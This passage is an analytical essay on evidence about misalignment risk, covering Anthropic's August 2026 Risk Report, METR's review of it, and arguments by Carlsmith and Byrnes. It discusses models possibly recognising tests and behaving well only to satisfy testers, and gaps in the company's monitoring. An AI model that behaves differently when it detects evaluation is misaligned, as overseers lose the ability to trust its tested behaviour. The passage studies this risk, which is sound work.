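A company that sells a model has to judge whether the model will still behave well when the stakes are higher. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It treats known flaws separately from those the company may have missed, and concludes that a severe hidden flaw affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, attempts to create such flaws on purpose, and tests of the current models. The report acknowledges that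 models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

That last possibility weakens evidence from good behaviour in general. METR (2026) raised the same concern in March, in its review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. If a model can detect when it is being tested, its good answers may show only that it can predict what testers want to see, an ability both sides of the dispute already accept it has.

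Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its success in training good values. They thought the evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The company's monitoring also looked weaker in light of examples it had left out of the public version.

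The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Within those limits, their reason for the verdict matters more to this dispute than the verdict itself. If good values kept the risk low, it need not rise as models become more capable, but if limited ability keeps it low, the reassurance will no longer hold as models improve, however well they can explain what people value.

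Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), explains why more testing may not be enough. Developers can train and test a model only in situations where bad behaviour would be survivable, but they also need it to behave well in situations where it wouldn't be. The model's knowledge of human values helps because developers can tell it what they want in ordinary language. They still have to learn from the safe situations alone whether it will follow those instructions in the dangerous ones.

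Byrnes doubts that language models are the right evidence. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that they behave in fairly human ways because they learned by imitating human writing. He expects a later kind of AI, closer to the brain in design, to learn much more from reward. Such an AI might understand people just as well without having picked up their habits. Yudkowsky's warnings would then still apply to it, despite Barnett's evidence from language models. How much this matters depends on whether the most powerful systems continue to start from human text, and on how much of what they learn from it remains after the reinforcement learning that companies add.
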